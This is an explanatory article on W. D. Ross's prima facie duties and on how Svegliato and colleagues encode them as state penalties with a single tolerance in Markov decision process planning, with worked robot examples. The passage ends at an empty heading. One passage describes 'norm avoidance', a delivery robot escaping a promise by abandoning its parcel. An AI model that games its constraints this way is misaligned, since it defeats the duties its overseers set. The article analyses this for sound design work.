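# Ross's prima facie duties as penalties with a violation limit in Markov decision process planning

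## Ross's duties and planning with Markov decision processes

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) based his account of right action on prima facie duties, which are basic moral considerations such as having made a promise or being able to help someone in distress. He held that there are several of these duties, that any one can give way to another, and that which one prevails depends on the circumstances. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), the computer scientists Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein of the University of Massachusetts Amherst built a version of this idea into planning software. Their planner looks for the best way to do its task while keeping the expected total penalty for neglected duties within a set tolerance. It uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step choice when outcomes are uncertain.

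### Ross's theory

The theory comes from Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). In the second chapter, he asks what makes right acts right. Philosophers had already given two simple answers. Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, have no exceptions. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, a view Ross called ideal utilitarianism.

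Ross thought that neither Kant's view nor Moore's fit what people really think about cases like the following. A man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but he could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. Surely he should break it. Kant's view gives the wrong verdict here, and Ross thought Moore's gives the right one for the wrong reason. On Ross's account, there is a duty to relieve distress as well as a duty to keep promises, and the man should help because in these circumstances helping is "more of a duty", whether or not it also yields more good.

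Ross used a second case, with numbers, to distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would bring A 1,000 units of good, while some other act would bring 1,001 units to B, to whom no promise was made, and that everything else is equal. On Moore's view, we should break the promise. Ross doubted that anyone would really think so, and held that only a much greater disparity would justify breaking it. He used the units only for the sake of argument. He assumed that good comes in definite amounts, but added in a footnote that we cannot say with any confidence what those amounts are.

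Ross defines a prima facie duty as a characteristic that an act has because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise. An act with this characteristic would be a duty proper if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. The duty proper is what the person actually ought to do, and it depends on all the morally significant kinds to which the act belongs. Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie duty" because it refers strictly to something that bears on duty, not to a special sort of duty. He also meant an objective fact about the situation, whereas "prima facie" suggests a first impression that might turn out to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *William David Ross* (2010) explains more plainly that each prima facie duty picks out a consideration that counts for or against an act.

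Ross compared prima facie duties to forces in physics. Gravity pulls a body in one direction, but how the body moves also depends on the other forces acting on it. Similarly, an act tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and tends to be right because it relieves distress, but whether it is right depends on its whole nature. Ross noted that the comparison is limited, because a force causes motion but a broken promise does not cause wrongness. A duty still applies when another outweighs it, just as a force still acts on a body when other forces overcome it. Someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to help feels compunction, though not shame or repentance, and should somehow make it up to the person they made the promise to.

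Ross listed seven types of prima facie duty and gave a ground for each.

| Duty | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise one has made, including implicit ones such as the undertaking not to lie that comes with entering a conversation |
| Reparation | A wrong one has done earlier |
| Gratitude | Services that other people have done for one |
| Justice | An actual or possible distribution of happiness that does not match people's merit |
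| Beneficence | The existence of other beings whose virtue, intelligence or pleasure one can increase |
| Self-improvement | The fact that one can improve one's own virtue or intelligence |
| Non-maleficence | The fact that some things are bad in themselves, so that one ought not to bring them upon others |

Ross did not claim that his list of duties was complete or final. He argued that justice, beneficence and self-improvement all fall under one general principle, that we should produce as much good as possible, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts five basic duties rather than seven. Fidelity, reparation and gratitude do not fit under that principle because they depend on what a particular person did in the past. Ross thought Moore had overlooked such past acts.

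Ross's remarks on how much each duty weighs are slightly in tension. He wrote that each morally significant relation between people is the basis of a duty that is "more or less incumbent on me according to the circumstances of the case", and that he could see no general rules for estimating the comparative stringency of duties. Yet he also ranked some of them. He held that non-maleficence is more stringent than beneficence, and that we should not in general think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give alms to another. He thought promise-keeping should normally come before benevolence, unless the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. He also attributed "a great deal of stringency" to the duties of keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning services.

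The words "normally" and "in general" are important qualifications in these passages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* takes Ross to reject a ranked hierarchy of duties but to observe that some tend to take precedence, which seems the natural reading. These tendencies hold in most cases, but not all. Duties of the same type can also differ in weight. In his later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Ross held that a promise to visit a sick friend binds more than a promise to go to the theatre, an explicit promise more than a casual one, and a recent promise more than an old one.

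A person's duty proper is the act, of all those open to them, with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. The man with the appointment must therefore compare the balances of two acts and choose the better. Keeping the appointment is right as an act of fidelity and wrong because it leaves people to an accident he could have prevented. Breaking it is wrong as a breach of promise and right as a relief of distress. Ross gave no formula for the balance and wrote, quoting Aristotle, that "the decision rests with perception". He compared the verdict to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others, and whose overall beauty nobody deduces from the parts. He was as certain of the general principles as of the axioms of arithmetic, but he thought we never have more than a probable opinion about a particular act.

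H. W. B. Joseph objected to Ross's theory in 1931, arguing that our obligations are not "a heap of unrelated obligations". Forty years later, John Rawls complained that a theory with several principles and no account of how to weigh them is "but half a conception". Ross had already replied to this kind of objection in 1930. He argued that a utilitarian who counts both knowledge and pleasure as good must also decide which is the greater good in a given case, and has no principle for doing so either. This is a fair reply to Moore, who held such a view, but it doesn't explain how to weigh duties. A programmer has to specify this because a planner compares numbers.

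### The Markov decision process

An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a starting state (or a probability for each possible one). In a small invented example, a delivery robot works in a hospital corridor and there are two states. In the clear state, where the robot starts, the corridor is clear and the robot is on its way. In the blocking state, the robot has jammed and is blocking the corridor. The robot can go fast or slow in the clear state, but can only reset itself in the blocking state.

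| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Fast | 2 | Clear with probability 0.5, blocking with probability 0.5 |
| Clear | Slow | 1 | Clear for certain |
| Blocking | Reset | 0 | Clear for certain |

The reward measures progress on the task in one step, and the last column holds the transition probabilities. Both depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this condition, the Markov property, makes the state a sufficient summary of the past. A duty that arises from a past act, such as a promise made ten steps ago, can therefore affect rewards or transitions only if the current state records that act.

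A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The robot has two deterministic policies, always fast and always slow, and infinitely many randomised ones, which give each action a probability. Policies can depend on the whole history of a run, but the ones that matter here depend only on the current state.

A policy's score over a run with no fixed end is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting less. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes 1 − γ as the chance at every step that the run stops for good. The example uses γ = 0.5, much lower than usual, to keep the numbers round.

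The value of a policy in state s is the expected discounted total of rewards when the robot starts there:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

If the robot always goes slow, the value of the clear state is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If it always goes fast, the two states feed into each other, and one solves two equations together:

V(clear) = 2 + 0.5 × [0.5 × V(clear) + 0.5 × V(blocking)]

V(blocking) = 0 + 0.5 × V(clear)

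Always going fast is worth 3.2 from the clear state and 1.6 from the blocking state, so it is the better policy despite the jams. If the reward for a fast step falls from 2 to 1.2, a fast step still earns more than a slow one, but always going fast is worth only 1.92 from the clear state, while always going slow is still worth 2. A good policy has to balance an action's immediate reward against the state it leads to, and Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, identifies this trade-off as the main difficulty of the subject.

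The last notion needed is the occupancy measure, written μ(s, a): the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. With the original rewards and the always-fast policy, the robot takes 1.6 discounted fast steps and 0.4 discounted resets. Where do these figures come from? The count for any state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times whatever flows in from the step before. Half of all fast steps lead to a jam, so the count for blocking is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.4. The count for clear is 1 for the start, plus 0.5 × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.4) = 0.6 for the returns, which makes 1.6. Together the counts come to 2, and they always will, since the total is 1/(1 − γ) under every policy. (Some writers multiply everything by 1 − γ so that the total is 1. Svegliato and colleagues do not.)

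Occupancy measures make a policy's value easy to compute. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results gives 1.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.2, the same value as before. Every occupancy measure also corresponds to a policy, as *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes, and dividing the count for each action by the count for its state recovers that policy. A planner can therefore search tables of nonnegative numbers that satisfy the flow equations, rather than searching policies, and pick the table with the highest total reward. Because the total and the equations are both linear in the counts, this is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely.

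### A constraint on a policy and a term in the reward

The hospital might require that the expected discounted number of steps the robot spends blocking the corridor not exceed 0.2. This is a constraint on the policy, so faster delivery cannot make up for exceeding the limit.

Always going fast produces 0.4 discounted blocking steps, which exceeds the allowance of 0.2. Always going slow meets the limit because it produces none, but it leaves the whole allowance unused. The best policy lies between them and is easy to find with the occupancy measure. Each discounted fast step leads to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 discounted blocking steps, so the allowance permits 0.8 discounted fast steps. The discounted counts of fast, slow and blocking steps must add up to 2, which leaves 2 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.0 for slow steps. In the clear state, the robot should therefore go fast with probability 0.8/1.8 = 4/9.

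| Policy | μ(clear, fast) | μ(clear, slow) | μ(blocking, reset) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Always slow | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Fast four times in nine | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.6 |

The hospital could instead subtract a penalty of λ from the reward for every step spent blocking. Always going fast is then worth 3.2 − 0.4λ, and always going slow is still worth 2. The robot does best to always go fast if λ is below 3, and to always go slow if λ is above 3. At exactly 3 all policies tie, so no value of λ makes the mixed policy, going fast four times in nine, better than every other policy.

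In general, an MDP without constraints always has an optimal deterministic policy, but under a constraint the best policy may have to randomise. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári concludes in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) that folding constraints into one reward with a fixed weight does not work, even with the best possible weight. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, likewise include constrained MDPs among the problems that no fixed reward function over states and actions can express. In some cases, though, a penalty can match a constraint. In the hospital example, a suitable penalty would have given the same policy as the constraint if the limit were 0, or 0.4 or above.

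Limits of this sort apply to the average over runs, so a single run can go well over. In two runs out of nine, the robot jams on its first move, which already adds 0.5 to the count. Whether a policy can meet the limit also depends on where the run begins. A robot that starts out jammed adds 1 to the count immediately, so no policy can stay within 0.2. Randomized policies can be hard to defend to the people they affect. Grand-Clément raises this worry about treatment decisions in healthcare, and Szepesvári raises it about autonomous driving. But ruling out randomized policies would leave only the always-slow policy in the hospital example, at 2.0 instead of 2.6.

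Svegliato and colleagues made their moral requirements a constraint and left the reward alone for two reasons. First, small changes to an objective can produce large and unpredictable changes in behaviour. For example, raising the charge from 2.9 to 3.1 switches the robot from always going fast to always going slow. Second, a single reward for task and ethics requires converting between things that have no common measure. This second reason is weaker than it looks, because a limit also implies an exchange rate, even though nobody has to say in advance how much delivery a blocked corridor is worth. Raising the hospital's limit from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the value of the best policy from 2.6 to 2.9, which is 3 units of delivery for each unit of blocking. This equals the charge at which the robot switched.

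## The encoding as penalties and one limit on their total

The hospital's limit covered a single nuisance, a blocked corridor. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein use the same kind of limit to cover several duties at once. *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020) sets out the idea in two pages, with prima facie duties as the only example. Their 2021 paper gives the constraint in full and adds encodings of divine command theory and virtue ethics.

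### Duties, penalties and tolerance

The system has three parts. A decision-making model, here an MDP, contains the information needed for the task and nothing about ethics. An ethical context holds the moral information. A moral principle is a function that takes a policy and returns true or false, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest value among those for which the function returns true. The principle classifies whole policies, not single actions, as moral or immoral.

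In the 2020 paper, an engineer chooses the first part, the decision-making model, and an ethicist chooses the second, the ethical context. In the 2021 paper, a developer chooses both. Either part can change without the other, at least in principle, and the model need not be an MDP. The group addressed the case where the system cannot observe its state directly in a 2024 paper with Qingyuan Lu and Stuart Russell, according to the *Shlomo Zilberstein* page on dblp, the computer science bibliography.

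For prima facie duties, the ethical context is a triple ⟨Δ, φ, τ⟩:

- Δ is the set of duties.
- φ is the penalty function. It gives a positive number φ(δ, s) for neglecting duty δ in state s.
- τ is the tolerance, the upper limit on the expected total penalty.

In the 2020 paper's demonstration, a robot crosses a library modeled as a grid of squares and occasionally slips sideways. Its two duties, Quiet Operation and Personal Space, are meant to stop it from being too loud or coming too close to someone.

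The formulas also need a list of the duties that count as neglected in each state, written Δₛ. This list is not part of the triple, but someone has to write it, and much of the moral judgment goes into it. For convenience, p(s) denotes the sum of φ(δ, s) over all the duties in Δₛ, which is the total penalty for being in state s.

The expected cumulative penalty J of a policy π, starting from state s, is then

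J(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) × [p(s′) + J(s′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and T is the probability of reaching each one. The policy picks an action, the action leads to some next state, and the robot incurs the charge for that state plus whatever it can expect to incur from there on. The policy satisfies the moral principle if

Σ d(s) × J(s) ≤ τ

where d(s) is the probability of starting in s. If the robot always starts in the same place, the condition is just that J in that place is at most τ.

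### One more row in the linear program

Svegliato and colleagues add one row to the standard linear program in occupancy measures.

To derive the row, take a single action. Each time the policy takes action a in state s, it reaches s′ with probability T(s, a, s′) and incurs p(s′) there, so the expected charge for taking the action once is the sum of T(s, a, s′) × p(s′) over the next states. Multiplying this by the number of times the policy takes the action, and adding up over all states and actions, gives the moral constraint:

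Σ μ(s, a) × [Σ T(s, a, s′) × p(s′)] ≤ τ

The outer sum runs over states and actions, and the inner sum over next states. Everything in the square brackets is known before planning starts, so the row is a weighted sum of the unknown counts and the program stays linear.

In the hospital example, suppose that there is one duty, to keep the corridor free, and that neglecting it costs 1 in the blocking state. Only a fast step can lead to that state, with probability 0.5, so the whole moral constraint comes down to

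0.5 × μ(clear, fast) ≤ τ

The earlier limit of 0.2 discounted blocking steps corresponds to a tolerance of 0.4, which again allows 0.8 fast steps. The figure doubles because the row counts the penalty for a state when the robot takes the step that leads there, one step earlier than the occupancy measure counts the state, and γ = 0.5. The starting state adds no penalty, because no action led to it. A robot that started out jammed could not meet the earlier limit whatever it did, but it can meet this one by resetting and then always going slow.

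Building the row takes at most 3|S|²|A||Δ| + 1 arithmetic and comparison operations, according to the 2021 paper, where |S|, |A| and |Δ| are the numbers of states, actions and duties. With two states, three actions and one duty, the bound is 37. With a thousand states, ten actions and five duties, it is about 150 million, which is still a small job for a computer.

Both papers print the program's objective with an error that anyone coding it should watch for. The printed formula adds up the rewards for all possible next states without weighting them by the transition probabilities. The 2021 paper's equation for the optimal value does include those weights.

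### The price of morality and realizability

A system that keeps to its duties may do its task less well. Svegliato and colleagues measure the loss by comparing two policies: the best one that satisfies the moral principle and the best one overall, which they call the optimal amoral policy. The price of morality, ψ, is the largest difference between the values of these policies in any state:

ψ = max |V_moral(s) − V_amoral(s)|

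With a tolerance of 0.4, the hospital robot's best moral policy has a value of 2.6 from the clear state and 1.3 from the blocking state. Always going fast has values of 3.2 and 1.6. The price of morality is the larger of the two differences, 0.6, or about 19% of 3.2. For the library robot, which takes a longer path to stay quiet and keep its distance, Svegliato and colleagues report a price of 12.7, or 15.2%.

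Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (2021), explain that they defined the price as the maximum loss, rather than the average or the sum, because the maximum is conservative and an average can hide a few badly affected states. They also found that the price does not always fall when the tolerance rises, even if the policy changes. A higher tolerance only adds to the policies that qualify, so the value weighted by the starting probabilities can't get worse, but the price depends on the worst state, whatever its starting probability.

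The worst state may be one that the robot never reaches. All the counts for such a state are zero, so the linear program doesn't determine what the robot would do there. The price of morality can then depend on how the software chooses actions for unreached states, so it seems safer to also report the loss from the starting state.

A system is realizable if at least one policy satisfies its moral principle. For duties, this is easy to check by ignoring the task, finding the policy with the lowest expected penalty, and comparing that penalty with the tolerance. The hospital robot is realizable at any tolerance because always going slow incurs no penalty. If a slow step also jammed the robot one time in ten, always going slow would still have the lowest expected penalty, but that penalty would be about 0.19, so no policy would satisfy a tolerance of 0.1.

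Nashed and colleagues count it as an advantage that an ethical constraint can rule out every policy, since this gives developers a reason to ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution. In their simulation of cars merging into one lane, a constraint based on the Golden Rule had no solution at tolerances below 0.5 once they added some risk of accidents. The 2021 paper on duties also lets a developer change the model or the ethical context "if deemed safe". That condition is loose, because the quickest way to make a system realizable is to raise τ until some policy satisfies the limit.

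A system can be realizable without being able to finish its task, because the definition requires only a policy that satisfies the moral principle. In the 2021 paper's driving example, a car can neglect its duties only on a road, and it can also stay where it is, which takes two minutes each time. A car that never leaves home incurs no penalty, so that system is realizable however strict the tolerance.

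### Discounting in J and in the program

In the 2021 paper, J and the row in the linear program weight penalties differently. J has no discount factor, so a penalty counts the same whenever it occurs. The row multiplies penalties by discounted occupancy measures, so later penalties count for less.

The gap can be large. Let γ be 0.95 and number the first action 0. A penalty of 1 from the action at step 20 then enters the row as 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Penalties of 1 at steps 21, 22 and 23 add up to 3 in J but only 0.97 in the row, which is within a limit of 1. A robot that neglects nothing in its first 59 actions could then incur a penalty of 1 at every step forever, and the row would still total only 0.97.

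Because discounting reduces the weight of later violations, someone who sets τ = 1 to mean "one violation per run, on average" would get a more permissive system than intended. The developers in the 2021 paper's user study had to enforce such a requirement. Their policies did result in one violation, as expected on a short drive, where discounting has little effect. With γ = 0.95, for example, a violation on the third action still counts as 0.90. Svegliato and colleagues give no discount factor for their driving experiments, so the difference between the discounted total and the actual number of violations there is unknown.

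When a task has no fixed end, J may not even be finite. If the hospital robot always goes fast, the formula gives

J(clear) = 0.5 × [1 + J(blocking)] + 0.5 × J(clear)

J(blocking) = J(clear)

Substituting the second line into the first gives J(clear) = 0.5 + J(clear), which no number satisfies. The robot keeps jamming, and the total grows without limit. The same happens if it goes fast with any fixed probability above zero. So among policies that don't track how long the robot has been running, only always going slow satisfies the moral principle taken literally, whether the tolerance is 0.4 or 400. But the row allows going fast four times in nine at a tolerance of 0.4.

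The simplest repair is to change the definition of J so that it matches the program:

J(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) × [p(s′) + γ × J(s′)]

With the extra γ, the weighted total of J over starting states equals the left side of the row. This definition is reasonable if a run actually has probability 1 − γ of stopping at each step, because the discounted total is then the expected number of penalty units before the run stops. It's much less natural for a car that will certainly drive to the end of its route.

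A developer who wants the undiscounted total has to change the program instead. If every run is sure to end, the developer can set γ to 1 for both rewards and penalties. Another option is to keep the discounting and cancel it in the penalties. Since φ may vary with the state, this works if the state records the number of steps taken so far. Dividing the penalty for a state reached by the action at step t by γᵗ then makes every penalty count in full, but this requires a separate copy of each state for each step. Discounting the rewards and leaving the penalties undiscounted generally doesn't give a linear program in μ. The penalties would need a second set of counts, and the requirement that both sets come from the same policy is not linear.

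The 2020 paper has the same undiscounted J but leaves the moral constraint as a general symbol, so the mismatch becomes visible only in the 2021 paper, which writes the constraint out. Two later papers by members of the group don't resolve the mismatch. Nashed and colleagues' paper on moral communities covers utilitarianism, the Golden Rule and Rawls's veil of ignorance, and has no formula for prima facie duties. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, discuss constraints only in general terms.

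### A constraint instead of a changed reward

But that 2023 paper gives the fullest version of the group's case against putting ethics into the reward. The 2021 paper gave two reasons, unpredictable effects and the lack of a common measure. Nashed and colleagues add that there is no theory for working out which reward function will produce a given behaviour in an arbitrary MDP, so the developer changes a number, solves the problem again and checks the resulting behaviour. They also point out that a planner with a single reward will always accept any bad outcome in exchange for a large enough later gain. Even so, they describe changing the reward as the most popular method in practice, because it is the easiest.

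A limit is more predictable than a charge in some respects. The hospital robot's best policy jumped from one extreme to the other as the charge for blocking passed 3, but it changes only gradually as the tolerance rises. A limit also guarantees that the expected penalty stays below a number the developer chose, which a charge does not. However, Nashed and colleagues concede in the paper on moral communities that predicting which policy the planner will pick within the limit "remains challenging".

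Svegliato and colleagues also compare their method with two others that keep ethics separate in some way. An ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed in 2008, checks whether each action is required, permitted or prohibited as it comes up. Svegliato and colleagues object that a governor considers only the immediate step, whereas their planner considers the whole sequence. A 2018 method by Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz does look ahead, but it gives numerical weights to both the task and the norms, so Svegliato and colleagues think it can't guarantee ethical behaviour.

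The argument about common measures is harder to sustain, because the same problem arises within the ethical context. The planner no longer has to convert a broken promise into minutes of driving time, but φ still has to express a broken promise and an injured pedestrian in the same units, since the constraint adds the two penalties. Ross would have found this conversion at least as doubtful as the one the constraint avoids.

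### What the formulas imply about duties

All the duties share a single tolerance. If the penalty is 1 for making noise and 3 for crowding someone, a tolerance of 3 lets the library robot make noise three times or crowd someone once, and the planner chooses between them by how much time each saves. A developer can instead set a separate limit for each duty, because the 2021 paper allows several moral principles to apply together. Each duty would then have its own triple and row, and the program would stay linear.

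Penalties attach to the states that the robot enters, not to its acts. Two actions that lead to the same state therefore incur the same penalty there, even if one is a deliberate shove and the other an accident. Where the difference matters, the state has to record it. In the driving example, the car's speed is part of the state, so accelerating too hard takes the car into a state that carries a penalty. A promise likewise has to be part of the state for as long as it binds. The task model therefore contains more ethics than the division into parts suggests. These additions can also make the model much larger, because each new yes-or-no fact can double the number of states.

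The encoding does not reward fulfilled duties. Every penalty is positive and p(s) covers only neglected duties, so keeping ten promises does not offset breaking one. Ross, by contrast, weighed what makes an act right against what makes it wrong. The difference is often harmless. If the robot is certain to meet one person who needs help, a penalty of 2 for passing by ranks its options the same way as a reward of 2 for stopping. But a robot that can choose its route may avoid the corridor where someone needs help, and then it neglects no duty and incurs no penalty. A reward for helping would give it a reason to go there.

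Finally, φ may vary with the state, so the same duty can weigh more in one situation than in another. In the driving example, the penalties change with pedestrian traffic. The state also determines which other duties the robot is neglecting, so the penalties can reflect interactions between duties even though they are summed. If breaking a promise is worse when it also involves a lie, the developer can enter a higher penalty for the states where both occur. The planner uses only the total p(s). One duty with a penalty of 5 leads to the same plan as two duties with penalties of 2 and 3, so the division into duties matters only to the people who write the penalties and have to justify them.

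## Choosing the duties and setting their penalties

Before the planner can run, a developer must decide which duties to include, which states count as neglecting each one, and how large the penalties are. In Svegliato and colleagues' driving example, the car has two duties, smooth operation and careful operation. It neglects smooth operation if it drives 10 mph below the speed limit when pedestrian traffic is light. It neglects careful operation if it drives 10 mph above the limit at any time, or at the limit when pedestrian traffic is heavy. The library robot's duties, quiet operation and personal space, are just as specific to its job.

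### Domain rules and moral duties

None of these four duties is on Ross's list, but a developer could derive most of them from it. Careful Operation is mainly non-maleficence towards pedestrians. Quiet Operation seems to be a mixture, because noise harms readers a little and anyone who enters a library implicitly promises to keep quiet. Ross similarly thought that the duty to obey the law arises partly from gratitude for what one's country has provided, partly from an implicit promise that comes with living there, and partly from the good that laws do.

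Rules like these are practical because a car can measure its speed, whereas no sensor detects non-maleficence. But a rule leaves out the reason behind it, so the two can disagree in particular cases. A library robot that sounds an alarm because of a fire neglects Quiet Operation, although it is protecting the people the rule is for. A car that passes a small child at the speed limit on an otherwise empty street neglects neither of its duties. A developer who started from non-maleficence would at least have to ask who might get hurt in each state.

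Research on self-driving cars has many examples of this problem. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on cars that learn from rewards, and judged that at least 13 of them built rules of thumb for good driving into the reward. One publication penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes, not prescribing how to achieve them. For the library robot, "came within a metre of a reader" would therefore be a better condition for neglect than "left the centre of the aisle".

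They also warn against measuring the same outcome twice, which the smooth operation duty may do. The car's reward already depends on journey time, which discourages driving slowly in light traffic even without the duty. Driving at the speed limit is faster on all but short roads, and it neglects neither duty. Removing smooth operation would probably barely change the car's plans.

### What counts as neglect

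Ross thought that only the outcome decides whether someone has done a duty. Someone who promised to return a friend's book has done their duty if it arrives, even if they packed it carelessly. But if they packed it carefully and a dishonest postman stole it, they haven't yet done their duty and must send another copy. The careful sender would deserve more praise, but Ross regarded that as a separate question. Penalties attached to states fit this view well, because the robot receives the penalty whenever the parcel fails to arrive, however sensible the robot's route was.

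*Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (2020) defines a promise more leniently, as a deadline T and a probability p. An agent keeps it by following a policy that brings about the promised result by T with probability at least p. If p is 0.9, the agent can fail to deliver one time in ten and still keep its commitment. Ross would say that it owes another copy each time it fails. A developer has to choose between these definitions before specifying when the robot neglects a promise.

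The planner adds the penalty every time the robot enters a state that counts as neglecting the duty, so the total depends on how long the neglect counts. If a late parcel counts as neglect until it arrives, the total grows with the delay. If only the moment when the deadline passes counts, a parcel that is one step late adds the same penalty as one that never arrives. The total also depends on the length of a step, since a robot that blocks a corridor for a minute incurs the penalty 60 times if a step is one second long and 120 times if it is half a second.

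### Whose interests the duties cover

The list of duties also determines whose interests count, usually implicitly. Nashed and colleagues use the term moral community for everyone whose welfare a system should take into account. A utilitarian planner needs an explicit list of its members because it adds up their welfare. A planner with prima facie duties needs no such list, so its moral community depends on which duties the developer included and when they apply. A duty to tell the truth covers only those who can communicate. A duty to stay in lane protects the people in the car and other motorists, but it may do little for cyclists, pedestrians, construction workers or emergency vehicles.

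Nashed and colleagues don't think an implicit moral community is always worse. An explicit one requires a model of each stakeholder, which takes more work and computing time. But a developer who has to list the stakeholders is less likely to forget one. A developer using an implicit community can guard against this with little effort by writing the list anyway and checking which duty covers harm to each group. In the driving example, pedestrians appear only as light or heavy traffic, and cyclists do not appear at all. Svegliato and colleagues discuss a car whose duties cover pedestrians but not wildlife, and say that the owner's manual should mention this.

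Programmers need help from others to draw up the list of duties. Nashed and colleagues recommend relying on people from the affected communities to identify the stakeholders, then holding discussions with those stakeholders, perhaps mediated by social scientists. They doubt that large online surveys could replace these discussions, because the answers are not specific enough to the application.

### Duties that rest on the past

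Several of Ross's own duties could apply to a delivery robot. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Duty | The robot neglects it when | The state must record |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | It bumps into someone | Where people are |
| Beneficence | It leaves someone who has fallen and needs help | Who needs help |
| Fidelity | A promised parcel has not arrived by its deadline | The promise and the time left |
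| Reparation | It has spilled something and not had it cleaned up | The spill and whether the robot has dealt with it |
| Gratitude | It ignores a porter who once freed it and now needs the lift | Who has helped it |

(Self-improvement has no obvious meaning for such a robot, and justice in Ross's sense would require it to know people's merit.)

The robot needs only facts about the present to apply the duties of non-maleficence and beneficence. Fidelity, reparation and gratitude depend on past acts, so the state has to record them. Otherwise, a robot in the lobby with a parcel it had promised to deliver by now would be in the same state as one that had made no promise, and would incur the same penalty.

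Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, give a general method for adding such records. The developer writes each rule about the past, such as bringing coffee only after someone has asked for it, as a logical formula, and an algorithm turns the formula into a small machine with a finite number of settings. The new state combines the old state with the current setting of every machine. If S is the old set of states and Q₁ to Qₘ are the sets of settings, the new set is

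Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ × S

so the number of states is the product of their sizes. Adding a rule adds one more factor and leaves the others alone.

To see how quickly this grows, suppose the robot works in a building with 50 places and either carries a parcel or does not, which makes 100 states. If the robot may promise to deliver a parcel within at most ten steps, the record of the promise needs 12 values: one for "no promise", ten for the number of steps left, and one for "deadline just missed". A thirteenth value, "amends owed", will be useful below.

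| What the state records about promises | Values of the record | States in total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 100 |
| Whether a promise is pending | 2 | 200 |
| The steps left, or that the deadline has just passed | 12 | 1,200 |
| The same, and whether the robot owes amends | 13 | 1,300 |
| The same, for one promise at a time to any of five people | 61 | 6,100 |
| The same, for separate promises to all five people at once | 13⁵ = 371,293 | 37,129,300 |

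A single promise is easy to handle. It makes the state space 13 times as large, and the bound on the work of building the moral constraint, which rises with the square of the number of states, becomes 169 times as large. Several simultaneous promises are much harder to handle. The robot can never reach many of the combinations, so the true number would be smaller than 37 million, and Brafman and colleagues show how to generate only the states it can reach. They also prove that the combined model is as small as possible if each machine is. Even so, a developer would probably want to limit how many promises the robot can make at once.

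If the promise record returns to "no promise" whenever the robot has no parcel, the robot can evade its promise by leaving the parcel in a stairwell. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls this norm avoidance. Under its test, an agent is responsible for a norm ceasing to apply if its action made this more likely than some other available action would have. A simpler solution in the promise example is to clear the record only when the parcel arrives or the recipient releases the robot from its promise.

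### What a broken promise leaves owed

The value "amends owed" represents Ross's point that someone who rightly breaks a promise should still make it up to the other person. The record takes this value in the step after a missed deadline and keeps it until the robot has brought the parcel and apologised. Every state with this value counts as neglecting reparation. Ross's duty of reparation arises from a wrongful act, and a justified breach is not wrongful, so the amends may instead be what remains of the duty to keep the promise, though the record is the same under either reading.

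Suppose that the robot is certain to come across someone who has fallen, and that stopping to help will make it miss its deadline. The penalties are 20 for leaving the person, 5 for missing the deadline and 1 for every step in which the robot owes amends. Leaving discounting aside, the possible plans cost:

| Plan | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| Pass the person and keep the promise | 20 |
| Stop, then go straight to the recipient, owing amends for 4 steps | 5 + 4 = 9 |
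| Stop, then never make amends in the remaining 30 steps | 5 + 30 = 35 |

With a tolerance of 9, the robot has to stop and then go straight to the recipient, which seems to be what Ross would want. Without the reparation penalty, a robot that stopped would incur a penalty of 5 whatever it did next, and it would go to the recipient only if doing so helped with its task. A higher tolerance would allow the robot to delay its amends, or to pass the person by with a small probability.

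In logic, a contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that comes into force when another is violated. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to order more. In another example, a drone ought to reach a checkpoint, but if it slips towards a playground, it ought to return to the start and try again. The researchers forced the drone off course and verified that the duty to return held from there. A developer should test the promise record in the same way, because a robot that rarely breaks a promise gives few chances to observe what it does afterwards.

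### A common unit

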